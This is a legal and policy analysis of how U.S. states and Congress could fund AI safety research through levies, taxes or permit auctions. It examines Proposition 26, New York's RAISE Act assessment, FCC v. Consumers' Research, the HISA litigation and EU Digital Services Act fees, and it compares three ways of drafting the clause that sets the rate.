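An AI safety research levy would have had a good chance under these rules. For example, the legislature could have charged developers a total of $50 million a year, split among them according to revenue, for research on stopping AI models from helping people make biological weapons. Chin's reasoning covers future harm as well as past harm, and preventing an injury mitigates it at least as well as treating the victims does.

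Developers would have disputed the causal link between their models and harm. Doctors can measure the lead in a child's blood, but a developer could say that its model hasn't helped anyone make a weapon. Developers would also have asked why the programme should cost $50 million rather than $5 million. The state would find that harder to answer for research than for blood tests, because it can count the children who need testing.

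California already had a regulatory fee on oil manufacturers that paid for research. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of Proposition 26* (2010) says the fee funded research and demonstration projects, along with recycling incentives and inspections. The overview cited it as an example of a regulatory fee that benefits the public broadly, the kind that Proposition 26 would make harder to pass.

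California voters approved Proposition 26 in November 2010 with 52.41% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 26 (2010)*. It rewrote section 3 of the California Constitution's *Article XIII A* (2010) so that every "levy, charge, or exaction of any kind" that the state imposes is a tax unless it fits one of five exceptions. The state now also bears the burden of proving that a charge is not a tax, that it covers no more than reasonable costs, and that each payer's share is fair.

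The exceptions cover little research. Two of them apply to benefits, privileges, services and products that the state provides directly to the payer and not to those who don't pay. Testing a company's own model would qualify, but published research would not, because every other developer can read it for free.

Another exception covers the reasonable cost of issuing licences and permits, of investigations, inspections and audits, and of enforcing the results. If California licensed frontier models, it could probably charge developers the cost of designing the tests its inspectors use. But a ten-year research programme on controlling future models is too remote from any inspection to qualify. Even a cost-sharing assessment like New York's might be contested in California, because reading the reports companies submit is not obviously an inspection or an audit.

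The exception for the use of state property doesn't help, because developers have little need for state property. Under the exception for fines, the legislature could, by a simple majority, reserve the penalties under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, for safety research. But the income would be unpredictable, and there would be none if every developer obeyed the law.

The new rule threatened many existing programmes. A UCLA analysis found that industry fees of the kind Proposition 26 targeted provided 65% of the state toxic substances department's $197 million annual budget, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). Jared Huffman, then a member of the Assembly, told the newspaper that paint makers had supported his bill charging them for the collection of leftover paint. He still had little hope of winning the two-thirds vote it needed, because Republicans opposed any new tax and held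 more than a third of the seats. So a levy can fail even if the companies that would pay it support it.

Democrats won 60 seats in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate in 2024, so they can now reach two thirds without Republican votes. The levy would still fail if seven Democrats in the Assembly or four in the Senate did not vote for it, and some Democrats represent districts where AI companies are large employers.

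The lead charge survived because Proposition 26 does not generally apply to older charges. The state tax department's *Business Taxes Law Guide* (CDTFA, 2026) still lists it as a regulatory fee. A drafter who copied the charge today would be relying on a rule that voters have since changed.

The safest course in California is to write the levy as a tax and pass it with the supermajority that a tax requires. The levy then doesn't have to match the cost of any programme, so it can raise a steady sum and build up a reserve. If legislators instead pass it as a fee by a simple majority and a court decides it is a tax, the levy is invalid and the state may owe refunds.

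Supporters could also put the levy on the ballot. California voters can adopt a state tax by a simple majority, as they did in 1988 with a cigarette tax that partly pays for research on tobacco-related disease. But a statewide campaign is expensive, and AI developers could easily afford to campaign against the levy.

### Selling permits to train models

California has also raised billions of dollars by selling emissions allowances to companies that need them. A 2006 act, again passed by a simple majority, required the State Air Resources Board to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The Board set a declining cap and made large emitters hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. By the start of 2015 it had given away about 500 million allowances and auctioned about 75 million. Business groups argued that the auctions were an illegal tax.

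Writing for a divided appeals court in *California Chamber of Commerce v. State Air Resources Board*, Justice Duarte (2017) rejected the argument that the state's allowance auctions were a tax. She did not apply the test from the lead case, because the state had never presented the auctions as a regulatory fee. In her view, a tax is compulsory and gives the payer nothing of specific value. The auctions met neither condition, because a company can cut its emissions instead of buying allowances, and an allowance is a valuable asset that it can resell. Speculators had also bought allowances voluntarily, in the hope of a profit, which people do not do with taxes.

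Hull dissented in *California Chamber of Commerce v. State Air Resources Board*. He denied that buying allowances was voluntary for Morning Star, a food company that had joined the lawsuit. The trial judge, who had upheld the auctions but found the question close, had also noted that a company could avoid the system completely only by cutting its emissions to zero, which is usually impractical.

A legislature could copy this system for AI by capping the computing power that companies may use to train frontier models, auctioning tradable permits, and spending the proceeds on safety research. A developer that didn't want to pay could train a smaller model. But the permits would raise money only if the cap were tight enough to make them scarce, so the state would have to restrict AI development to fund the research, which is a much larger intervention than a levy.

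The 2017 ruling also protects a new auction less than it first appears to, because the climate act dated from 2006 and the court applied the law as it stood before Proposition 26. The constitution now exempts a charge for a privilege only up to the cost of granting it, and a permit to train a model looks very much like a privilege. A lawyer could still argue that the state doesn't "impose" a price that a company chooses to pay. But when the legislature extended the climate programme in July 2017, its leaders gathered two thirds of the votes anyway.

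Opponents tried to close the remaining gap with a ballot initiative. According to an opinion published by California Courts, the initiative would have classified every charge imposed by the state as either a tax or an "exempt charge", and it listed the 2017 auction ruling among the decisions it was meant to reverse. The state Supreme Court removed it from the ballot in 2024.

An agency couldn't easily impose the levy by itself either. The court in *Southern California Edison Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2014) upheld a charge on electricity customers for energy research, partly because the utilities regulator had created it without a new statute. But that regulator has broad powers under the state constitution, and no California agency has similar powers over AI developers.

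### What New York's assessment can pay for

New York doesn't require a two-thirds vote to pass a tax, so whether the levy is called a tax or a fee has less effect on the vote there. The wording of the state's new assessment limits its use for research, because the financial services department would have to count any research among the "direct and indirect costs" of administering the RAISE Act.

In accounting, an indirect cost is one that several activities share, such as rent, payroll or a legal department. Because the act covers indirect costs, the department can charge developers for part of the cost of the building where its AI office works. A research grant doesn't become an indirect cost of administering the act just because the research is about AI safety.

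Research therefore has to qualify as a direct cost of something the office must do. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the office a few duties that need technical knowledge. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents. From January 2028, it must also publish an annual report with recommended changes to the act and any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The annual report is the office's best argument for paying outside researchers.

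The argument is stronger for some projects than for others. If a developer reported that it had lost control of a model, the office could pay university engineers $300,000 to find out why, which would clearly be a cost of reviewing the incident. It is less certain that a $2 million study comparing how companies test for dangerous abilities would count as a cost of the office's duties. The office could use the results in its annual report, but a developer would answer that the office has to report only what it already knows and has no duty to pay for new research.

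A five-year, $20 million programme to invent better ways of controlling models would almost certainly not qualify. It isn't an operating expense in any ordinary sense, and the office could do everything the act requires without it.

The department's billing practice may be another obstacle. It bills the virtual currency companies it licenses four times a year based on estimates, then sends a fifth bill to correct for actual expenses, according to the trade publication Dodd Frank Update. If it bills AI developers the same way, it will have no surplus at the end of the year. A multi-year research grant would then depend on a new assessment each year, which a developer could contest every time.

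The legislature could solve most of this by adding "and research on the safety of frontier models" to the costs that the department may recover, with an annual dollar limit. The amended charge would look more like a tax, but New York could pass it by the same majority.

### Charges on technology companies in Washington and Maryland

Washington State already has a levy on a handful of very large technology companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and puts the money into an account for higher education and workforce training. The state created the levy in 2019 and simplified it in 2020. It applies to "select advanced computing businesses", which are companies in fields such as software, cloud computing and online search that belong to a group with more than $25 billion in worldwide revenue.

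The 2020 version charged 1.22% of a company's Washington income from services, up to $9 million a year for each corporate group. In 2025 the legislature raised the rate to 7.5% and the cap to $75 million, starting in January 2026. A group used to reach the cap at about $738 million of taxable income in the state, and now does at $1 billion. Above that level its bill stops growing, so the state gives up revenue to make the largest bills predictable.

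The cap may also have made the levy easier to accept. Microsoft's president had publicly supported a business tax for higher education in 2019. But in 2025 the legislature multiplied the cap by eight, and a developer negotiating over a research levy would have good reason to consider that a later legislature could do the same. Washington's legislature needs only a simple majority to pass a tax, because the state's Supreme Court struck down a voter-approved two-thirds rule in 2013.

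The earmark covers colleges' operating costs and staff pay as well as student aid, so legislators can use the account for expenses that the general budget would otherwise have to pay. A research levy that allowed spending on "AI safety and related university costs" would have the same weakness.

Washington uses worldwide revenue only to decide which companies owe the surcharge. Maryland also uses it to set the rate of its digital advertising tax, which funds public schools. A company with at least $1 million of digital advertising revenue in Maryland pays 2.5% of that revenue if its worldwide revenue is $100 million or more, and the rate rises in steps to 10% above $15 billion. The legislature passed the tax over the governor's veto in 2021, and companies and trade associations have been fighting it in court since.

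One of their main arguments rests on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 federal law that Congress made permanent in 2016. It bans state taxes on internet access and "discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if the state taxes an online transaction but does not generally tax a similar offline one. Maryland taxes banner advertisements on websites but not full-page advertisements in newspapers. The state answers that digital advertising is a different service because companies can use personal data to aim it at one person.

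In 2022 a Maryland trial judge accepted the companies' argument in a case brought by Comcast and Verizon, and also found that the tax violated the Commerce Clause and the First Amendment. The state's highest court threw out that decision in 2023 without deciding whether the judge was right, because the companies had not gone through the tax authorities and the Maryland Tax Court before suing. The ruling delayed their challenge by years, while the state continued to collect the tax.

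In January 2024 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that the charge was a tax and not a penalty, so the Tax Injunction Act kept most of the challenge out of federal court.

The remaining claim concerned speech. Maryland let companies raise their prices to cover the tax but forbade them to show it to customers as a separate fee, surcharge or line on the bill. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit ruled that this ban violated the First Amendment because it stopped companies from telling customers whom to blame for a higher price. The ruling left the tax in place. A drafter of an AI levy should leave out any such ban, since it doesn't help the research and gives payers an easy first win in court.

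The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a more serious problem for a research levy based on revenue. Frontier developers sell most of their services online. The state would collect the levy when a customer pays for a model's answer to a legal question, but not when the customer pays for a lawyer's answer in an office. The state could argue that no offline service is similar to a frontier model. This seems right for many uses, but a court might not agree for all of them.

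The act's definition of a tax excludes a fee for a specific privilege, service or benefit. A charge for testing a developer's own model could qualify for that exclusion, but a charge for public research would not. A research levy would be safer if it also applied to revenue from models that customers run offline on their own machines, because it would then not single out online sales.

Another option is to charge for the computing power used in training, which is not an online sale. But a state may tax only its fair share of an interstate business. If a company based in San Francisco trains its model in a Texas data centre, California can't simply charge for all the computing. The state would need a formula to calculate its share, which the company would probably dispute.

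### When federal law removes the duties

A state levy can satisfy all these rules and still lose its purpose if federal law overrides, or preempts, the state's AI regulation. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order created a group of Justice Department lawyers to bring such cases and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with laws the administration considers onerous. DWT considers the New York and California acts possible prime targets.

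The order doesn't cancel any state law, because only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised can do that. Unless a court or Congress intervenes, New York's assessment still takes effect in January 2027. But the threat to grants could work faster than a lawsuit, because a state could lose more in broadband money than a small research levy would raise.

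Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would have more force. It would bar states from imposing new duties involving transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for children, and states' own purchasing rules. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office refers to "new" obligations but lists laws that states have already passed among the bar's targets, including California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, so a court might have to decide what "new" means.

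Section 9 would shrink New York's assessment even though it doesn't mention money. Suppose the state's AI office spends $8 million a year reviewing safety frameworks and incident reports and $2 million on its register of developers. If Congress preempted the framework and reporting duties, the office could no longer charge for administering them, and the assessment would fall from $10 million to $2 million, assuming the register survived. Any research the office had justified as part of its reviews would also lose its funding.

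New York's severability clause wouldn't prevent this, because it only keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part.

A free-standing tax would not shrink this way. If New York charged 0.1% of developers' revenue from customers in the state and reserved the money for safety research, the amount raised wouldn't depend on whether the state could also demand incident reports. Section 9 concerns transparency, audits and reporting, none of which a tax return requires. The tax would be safest with its own definition of a frontier developer and its own collection rules. If it relied on the RAISE Act for either, a ruling against that act could stop the tax too.

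But Congress can preempt taxes too, as the Internet Tax Freedom Act shows, and the House has already tried to do so for AI. In May 2025 it passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by a vote of 99 to 1. The House text listed taxation among the requirements that states could not impose specifically on AI systems. It would have allowed some fees if they were reasonable, based on costs and the same for comparable systems that didn't use AI.

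Under that text, a cost-based fee would have been safer than a tax, whereas under section 9 the tax is safer. A state drafter can't know which version Congress will choose. A free-standing tax is still the better choice for research, because an exception for cost-based fees would protect very little beyond the costs of supervision. The state should also fund its grants from money it has already collected, so that a federal ban on future collection would not leave researchers unpaid halfway through a project.

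## Writing the clause that sets the rate

Any levy statute must either fix what each developer owes or give someone else rules for calculating it. The second option suits research because legislators can't predict what researchers will need in five years, but it lets a developer argue that the legislature has given away its power to tax.

The leading federal case on that argument is *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 on 27 June 2025. The disputed levy raises more than $8 billion a year under a statute that sets no rate or maximum. The majority upheld it for reasons that depend on its funding basic telephone and internet service, so a court might not uphold the same wording in a levy for safety research.

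### The contribution factor

A 1996 statute requires every company that provides interstate telecommunications to contribute to the Universal Service Fund. The fund pays for four programmes. One usually takes $9.25 a month off the phone bills of people on low incomes, and the others subsidise service in remote areas, in schools and libraries, and in rural hospitals.

Every quarter the FCC calculates a percentage, known as the contribution factor:

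contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the projected revenue of all contributing companies

Each company owes that percentage of its own projected revenue. In the Court's example, the fund needs 25% of all the companies' revenue in a quarter, so a company that expects $100 million in revenue that quarter owes $25 million. Companies may pass the cost on to their customers, and most do.

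The Universal Service Administrative Company, a private non-profit corporation owned by an association of telephone carriers, estimates what the four programmes will cost, adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts, and submits both figures to the FCC before the quarter begins. The FCC reviews the figures, changes them if necessary, and publishes the factor, which takes effect automatically unless the FCC revises it within 14 days. If the fund collects too much or too little in one quarter, the company corrects for the difference in the next.

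In December 2021 the FCC proposed a factor of 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, asked for a factor of 0%, arguing that the whole arrangement was unconstitutional. A carrier and several consumers joined it. The FCC took no action, the 25.2% factor took effect, and the challengers went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

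A three-judge panel of that court rejected the challenge in 2023, but the full court accepted it the following year. The majority suspected that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had then given the administrator too much, but it ruled on neither point. Instead, it held that the two delegations together were unconstitutional even if each was lawful alone. The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits had already sided with the FCC, as the law firm Pillsbury noted, so the Supreme Court had a split to resolve.

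### What makes "sufficient" a limit

Consumers' Research wanted a special rule for taxes, under which Congress could let an agency raise revenue only if the statute contained a number, such as a rate or a cap. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that the Court had already twice refused to make such a rule, in a 1928 tariff case and again, unanimously, in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989).

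She also pointed out that several agencies fund themselves through charges whose amounts Congress never set. The Federal Reserve Board collects from the regional reserve banks an amount "sufficient to pay its estimated expenses". The Comptroller of the Currency charges national banks what it finds "necessary or appropriate". A special rule for taxes would put such statutes in doubt unless courts could reliably tell fees from taxes, and Kagan thought that distinction too unclear to base such a rule on.

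A rule that required a statute to state a number would also have odd results. It would allow a statute that let the FCC collect any sum up to $5 trillion but reject one that set very tight limits only in words.

So Kagan applied the usual intelligible-principle test. Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to follow and the boundaries of its authority, and must give more guidance when the agency's power is broader. For a levy, that means guidance on how much the agency may raise and what it may spend the money on.

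On the first question, the 1996 statute uses the word "sufficient". Consumers' Research read the word as setting only a minimum, which would let the FCC collect as much as it liked above that amount. Kagan read it as setting a maximum too. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and your friend orders 500 boxes of pizza, your friend hasn't followed the instruction. Likewise, the FCC would break the law if it raised twice what the programmes cost.

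But a ceiling like this doesn't limit what the agency can raise if the agency can make the programmes as large as it wants. Kagan accepted this, and most of her opinion deals with the second question, which is what limits the programmes. The statute names the people and institutions the fund may help: people in rural and other expensive areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. It also limits the services they may receive. On her reading, a service must be essential to education, public health or public safety, a substantial majority of residential customers must already subscribe to it, and it must be possible to offer it at an affordable price.

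Of these limits, the one about existing customers does the most to contain the budget. It lets the FCC extend to the last few households what most households have already chosen to buy, so the limit depends on choices the agency doesn't control. Congress described universal service as an "evolving" level of service, and the FCC has moved from telephones to broadband. Kagan saw no problem with that because the criteria stay the same as the technology changes.

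Kagan offered the fund's record as evidence that the statute is strict. Carriers paid $7.4 billion in 1999 and $8.4 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented, started from 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled. Kagan's starting year is fairer because some of the programmes had barely begun in 1998. Still, steady spending is only weak evidence of a strict statute, since a cautious agency would have produced the same record under a loose one.

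The factor rose far faster than spending, from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025. Even on Gorsuch's figures, most of that increase came from a shrinking revenue base. The fund charges revenue from services that people have stopped paying for, such as long-distance calls. Any formula that divides a budget by revenue carries this risk, because it doesn't limit how high the rate can go if the revenue disappears.

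### Letting a private body propose the figures

The challengers' other argument, about the administrator, relied on *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the entire industry. The Court objected that the producers were private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they governed.

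Congress responded by rewriting the coal law. Boards of coal producers could now propose minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

Kagan thought the telephone fund clearly resembled the second coal law. The FCC appoints the administrator's board and approves its budget. The administrator may not make policy and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. Anyone who disagrees with a decision by the administrator can have the FCC review it afresh. Most importantly, no factor takes effect until the FCC has reviewed the estimates behind it.

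The challengers replied that this review was a rubber stamp, because the FCC hardly ever changed a figure. Kagan held that the number of changes doesn't matter as long as the agency has the power to make them. She added that, according to former FCC commissioners, the administrator shares its estimates early in informal discussions, so disagreements may never become public. This standard is generous, because an agency that had approved every proposal for 25 years could still meet it.

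That left the Fifth Circuit's theory that two lawful delegations can add up to an unlawful one. The judges had borrowed it from *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), which held that two layers of job protection for members of an accounting regulator together went too far in limiting the president's power to remove them. Kagan explained that both layers had restricted that same power, so each made the other worse. The delegation to the FCC raises a different question (whether an agency is legislating) from the delegation to the administrator (whether a private body is governing). If the answer to both is no, combining the delegations does not make them unlawful. The Supreme Court therefore reversed the judgment.

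For an AI levy, a board of scientists may therefore draft the research budget and even calculate each developer's share, but an official must be able to change the result before the bills go out. A statute that required the official to accept the board's figure, or to accept it unless it was "clearly unreasonable", would be more like the first coal law.

Gorsuch noted a related problem that some outside groups had raised in briefs to the Court but the challengers had not argued. Most of the administrator's directors represent groups that benefit from a larger fund, such as schools, hospitals and the carriers that sell to them, and this might violate due process. A board of AI safety researchers would have the same interest in a larger budget, so the drafter should at least bar its members from receiving the grants.

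### The votes behind the ruling

Two justices in the majority wrote separately. Brett Kavanaugh joined the whole opinion but thought it would be harder to justify giving such a power to an independent agency, whose leaders the president can't dismiss at will. He argued that voters can't hold anybody responsible for that kind of agency's decisions, so courts might need to apply a stricter test when Congress gives it such a power. He thought this concern didn't apply to the FCC because its statute doesn't protect commissioners from dismissal.

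His view creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to keep safety research out of politics. An independent commission would seem to be the natural body to set the levy, but choosing one would sacrifice some of the legal security that the case provides. The Great American AI Act draft avoids the problem by giving the power to a director inside the Commerce Department. Congress could still protect the researchers' independence by having someone other than the official who sets the levy choose the grants.

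Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine is valid, since nothing in the Constitution's text seems to forbid giving authority to private bodies. No other justice joined her opinion, so a drafter shouldn't rely on it.

Gorsuch, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, accepted the intelligible principle test for this case but argued that it requires more when Congress delegates a power as great as taxation. As far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate. Congress had sometimes fixed the total sum instead, but the only examples he had seen were property taxes, which the Constitution makes very hard to levy at a uniform rate.

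He thought this didn't threaten the bank regulators' charges, because those are fees, which can't exceed the cost or benefit they cover. A tax has no such built-in limit, so Congress has to supply one. *Skinner* was an easy case for him because the pipeline statute capped the total at 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the programme that year.

Gorsuch also disagreed with Kagan about the 1996 statute, which requires the FCC to "consider" whether a service is essential and widely used. For decades the agency had understood this to mean that a service need not satisfy every criterion, and Gorsuch accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it. He probably has the better reading of "consider", but Kagan's is now the law. Her reading shows that the majority thought the word "sufficient" could not limit anything without firm criteria.

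Gorsuch agreed that a $5 trillion cap would hardly guide an agency. But members of Congress would have to defend it to their voters, and he thought the Constitution intended exactly that. A drafter doesn't have to decide who is right, because a levy with both a realistic number and a clear list of purposes satisfies Kagan and mostly satisfies Gorsuch.

### The part of the fund the Court didn't approve

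In a footnote, Kagan declined to decide whether two other provisions of the statute are constitutional. They let the FCC pay for "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, and the criteria that saved the rest of the fund do not apply to these services. Gorsuch noted that the FCC had used the provisions to fund internet access in schools and, in 2024, Wi-Fi hotspots that students and library patrons could take home. He invited the challengers to contest the provisions next.

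The challengers could soon sue again, because the FCC sets a new factor every three months. The Court agreed that a dispute over one factor does not become moot when the quarter ends, since the same payers will face the next one. In September 2025 the FCC voted to stop funding the take-home hotspots and Wi-Fi on school buses, two of the services easiest to challenge. Ordinary internet access for schools still depends on the provisions that the Court left open.

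It is safer to leave out the catch-all that drafters often put at the end of a list of purposes, such as "and other research the director considers appropriate", and let Congress amend the list. In a research levy, that phrase would be the counterpart of "additional" services. It would give a developer a good argument that the list limits nothing, and a severability clause might not help if the director charged for all the research in a single rate.

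### Horseracing and the limits of a private regulator

Three days after the ruling, the Supreme Court told lower courts to apply it to horseracing, which has a much more powerful private body. In 2020 Congress put the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), a non-profit corporation, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The racing industry pays for it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. The Racing Biz's *Supreme Court sends HISA cases back to lower courts* reports that the order covered cases in the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits.

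The Fifth Circuit first struck down the law in 2022. At the time, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule was bad policy. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views. Congress then amended the law so that the FTC could "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules.

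Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, held that this amendment fixed the problem with rulemaking. But he found the Authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional, as he had in 2024, because the Authority can issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and seek injunctions without the FTC's approval. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but he held that this was not enough. TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA* quotes him as writing that the Supreme Court's ruling had not changed the question, which is still whether the private body is subordinate to the agency.

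The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for a unanimous panel that the Authority does not have the final say over rulemaking or enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). Hegarty pointed out in *Court of Appeals strikes a blow to HISA* (2026) that the Supreme Court may have to settle the disagreement.

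A research levy can avoid this dispute if the statute leaves billing and penalties to a government department, which has the staff and legal powers for the job. A private institute might reasonably propose a budget, but it doesn't need the power to fine developers that don't pay. If an institute must send the bills, a department should approve each penalty before it takes effect, because the Fifth Circuit, unlike the Sixth, does not consider later review sufficient.

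The Authority has also had trouble with its own levy for a reason unrelated to the Constitution. It used to divide its costs among racetracks partly by starts (each time a horse runs in a race) and partly by purses (prize money), so tracks with richer races paid more. TrueNicks' *NYRA Reaches Settlement With HISA Over Track Fees* reported that the New York Racing Association calculated it would owe about $9.7 million for 2025 under this formula and $4.2 million if only starts counted.

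Churchill Downs, the company behind the Kentucky Derby, sued in December 2024, arguing that the statute allows the Authority to count only starts. On 1 April 2026, Judge Benjamin Beaton agreed that using purses violated the statute, according to Daily Racing Form's *Churchill Downs Inc gets symbolic victory HISA suit*. He also called the purse formula arbitrary and capricious, and held that the Authority could not enforce its 2022, 2023 and 2024 assessments against Churchill Downs, according to TrueNicks' *CDI Prevails Over HISA in Fee Assessment Litigation*.

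The practical effect was small. Beaton did not cancel the earlier fee orders for everyone else, according to TDN's *Court Declares Previous Purse-Based Assessments “Unlawful”*. The Authority had also already switched to assessments based on starts alone at the beginning of 2026. The FTC (2026) had approved that change in December 2024, but a judge in a separate case brought by two Iowa horsemen sent its order back for a clearer explanation. The FTC reaffirmed the change this June. The judge dismissed the horsemen's seven other claims, according to TDN's *‘Things are different now’* (2026).

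Purses were a reasonable measure, since rich tracks can afford to pay more, but the statute didn't allow the Authority to add them. An agency administering an AI levy could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the statute divides the cost by revenue, and the agency decides that computing power is a better guide to risk and gives it half the weight. A developer with enormous data centres and few customers could sue and would win, however sensible the new formula was. A drafter who wants to let the agency combine measures has to list them in the statute and set the weight of each, or at least a range.

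### The method in the wrong document

The European Union lost a similar dispute over form. Its Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay the European Commission's costs of supervising them. Each platform's share depends mainly on how many users it has in the EU. The law caps the fee at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the previous year.

The Commission needed a common way to count users, because companies count them differently. It set out its method in the decisions that fixed each company's fee for 2023. Meta and TikTok sued, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both companies' fees. The judges considered the method an essential part of the fee, so the act required the Commission to adopt it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The fee decisions were implementing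 decisions, which don't go through that check.

The judges kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could adopt a method in the proper form. They did not order an immediate refund. An American drafter can't count on the same treatment. A California judge blocked the $100,000 visa payment because the agencies had skipped the required procedure, and a court could block a levy for the same reason.

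The problem is likely to arise with AI because "revenue" is hard to define. A company might sell a frontier model as part of a $30 monthly office software subscription that also includes email and storage, and someone has to decide how much of the $30 counts. If an agency first decides this in an invoice, the developer has an obvious procedural objection. The statute should require the agency to issue a public rule on how to measure the base, with a deadline before the first bill.

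Because the European cap depends on net income, a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and the profitable platforms cover its share. Meta complained about this. Several leading AI developers also spend more than they earn, so a cap linked to profit, unlike one linked to revenue, could excuse some of the companies whose models most need study.

### Three clauses for safety research

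The simplest of the three clauses considered here is also the weakest. It would require developers to pay "an amount sufficient to fund research on the safety of frontier models", taking the word "sufficient" from the telephone statute.

Once rural households have the phone and internet service that most other people already buy, a universal service fund only needs to keep it running. Safety research has no such stopping point, because a good result usually raises new questions and each more capable model adds others. One director might decide that 50 university grants of $1 million each are sufficient. The next might decide that researchers can't understand how a model learns to deceive people unless they train large models of their own, and ask for $5 billion of computing power. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, the first director would charge them 0.05% and the second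 5%, and both rates would fit the word "sufficient".

The criteria that helped the telephone fund survive in court would not help here. One was whether most households already have a service. The equivalent for safety research would be whether most developers already use a method, but those methods need a levy least. "Essential" is no easier to apply, because researchers disagree about which problems are essential, which is one reason to fund several approaches. A list of topics would limit what research the director could fund, but not how much of it. A study of whether models can help people make biological weapons might cost $200,000 or $200 million, depending on whether it used questionnaires or laboratory trials.

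A court might still uphold the clause. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking an intelligible principle, both in 1935, and it has approved loose wording since. In 2001 it let the Environmental Protection Agency set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". A judge can compare the agency's choice with measurements of how many people fall ill at a given level of pollution, but it is hard to see what evidence would show that $300 million of safety research is sufficient and $400 million is excessive.

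Gorsuch imagined a tax on university endowments, at any "just and reasonable" rate, to pay for "universal education". A levy "sufficient" for safety research would closely resemble that tax. The three dissenters would probably vote against such a clause, and they would need only two more votes to strike it down.

Even if the levy survives a constitutional challenge, collecting too much would violate the statute, because Kagan treats "sufficient" as a ceiling. A developer could sue every year, arguing that the budget was too high, and the judge would have to decide how much research the country needs.

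The Great American AI Act draft has a milder version of this weakness. Its fees cannot exceed the Center's costs, which limits charges for licensing or testing because the workload depends on how many companies apply. But the Center can also spend money on research, and those costs are whatever it decides to spend. The $100 million a year that the draft authorises caps appropriations but not fees.

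The second clause would fix a percentage, such as 0.1% of each developer's revenue from frontier models. This is the safest choice constitutionally because Congress sets the rate itself and leaves the agency almost no discretion, which should satisfy even Justice Gorsuch. Developers can also calculate their bills in advance.

The drawback is that funding would follow the industry's sales rather than research needs. If revenue grew fivefold in three years, so would the research budget, long before universities could train enough people to spend it well. If revenue collapsed, the programme would have to cancel projects, possibly just when struggling developers were cutting their own safety teams.

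The third clause would cap the annual research budget in dollars and divide it by the payers' total revenue, as the FCC does with its fund. These invented figures compare a fixed rate of 0.1% with a budget of $100 million:

| Developers' total revenue | A fixed rate of 0.1% raises | Rate needed for a $100 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 0.1% |
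| $500 billion | $500 million | 0.02% |

The capped budget gives researchers steadier funding and becomes less of a burden as the industry grows. Under it, Congress also decides how much is enough, which the word "sufficient" leaves open.

But the third clause needs some additions, starting with a maximum rate. Without one, it has the same weakness as the telephone fund, whose percentage rose as its base shrank. The risk is greater with AI because so few companies would pay the levy. If a company with 60% of the revenue stopped developing frontier models, the others would have to pay two and a half times as much. With a maximum of 0.2%, the levy in the first row would raise $40 million. That would be a painful cut for the programme, but the remaining developers would have less reason to campaign for repeal.

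The maximum rate also gives the levy some protection if the Court moves towards Gorsuch's view. He was willing to assume that a cap on the total might be enough, but he suspected that a domestic tax usually needs a rate. He was more comfortable with the 1928 tariff, where Congress had set a rate and let the president adjust it by up to half. Under the levy, the agency may choose any rate up to 0.2%, but only to raise a budget that Congress has capped. That cap gives the agency less room in one respect than the president had under the tariff.

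The statute should require every developer to pay the same percentage. The Constitution requires most federal taxes to apply at the same rate throughout the country, and Gorsuch warned that a cap on receipts alone doesn't guarantee this. The statute must also list the permitted research, because Kagan's $5 trillion example shows that she would not accept a number in place of guidance on how to use the money.

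The cap could instead follow the pipeline statute, which limited the charges to 105% of that year's appropriation. This would satisfy the courts, since the Supreme Court has already upheld that statute. But it would suit research poorly, because the levy would shrink whenever Congress cut the appropriation, and the main reason for a levy is steady income.

A fixed dollar cap loses value over time. If research costs rose by 3% a year, $100 million would buy only about as much research after ten years as $74 million buys today. Congress can prevent this by linking the cap to a published price index. The agency then only has to look up a number, so the link adds very little discretion.

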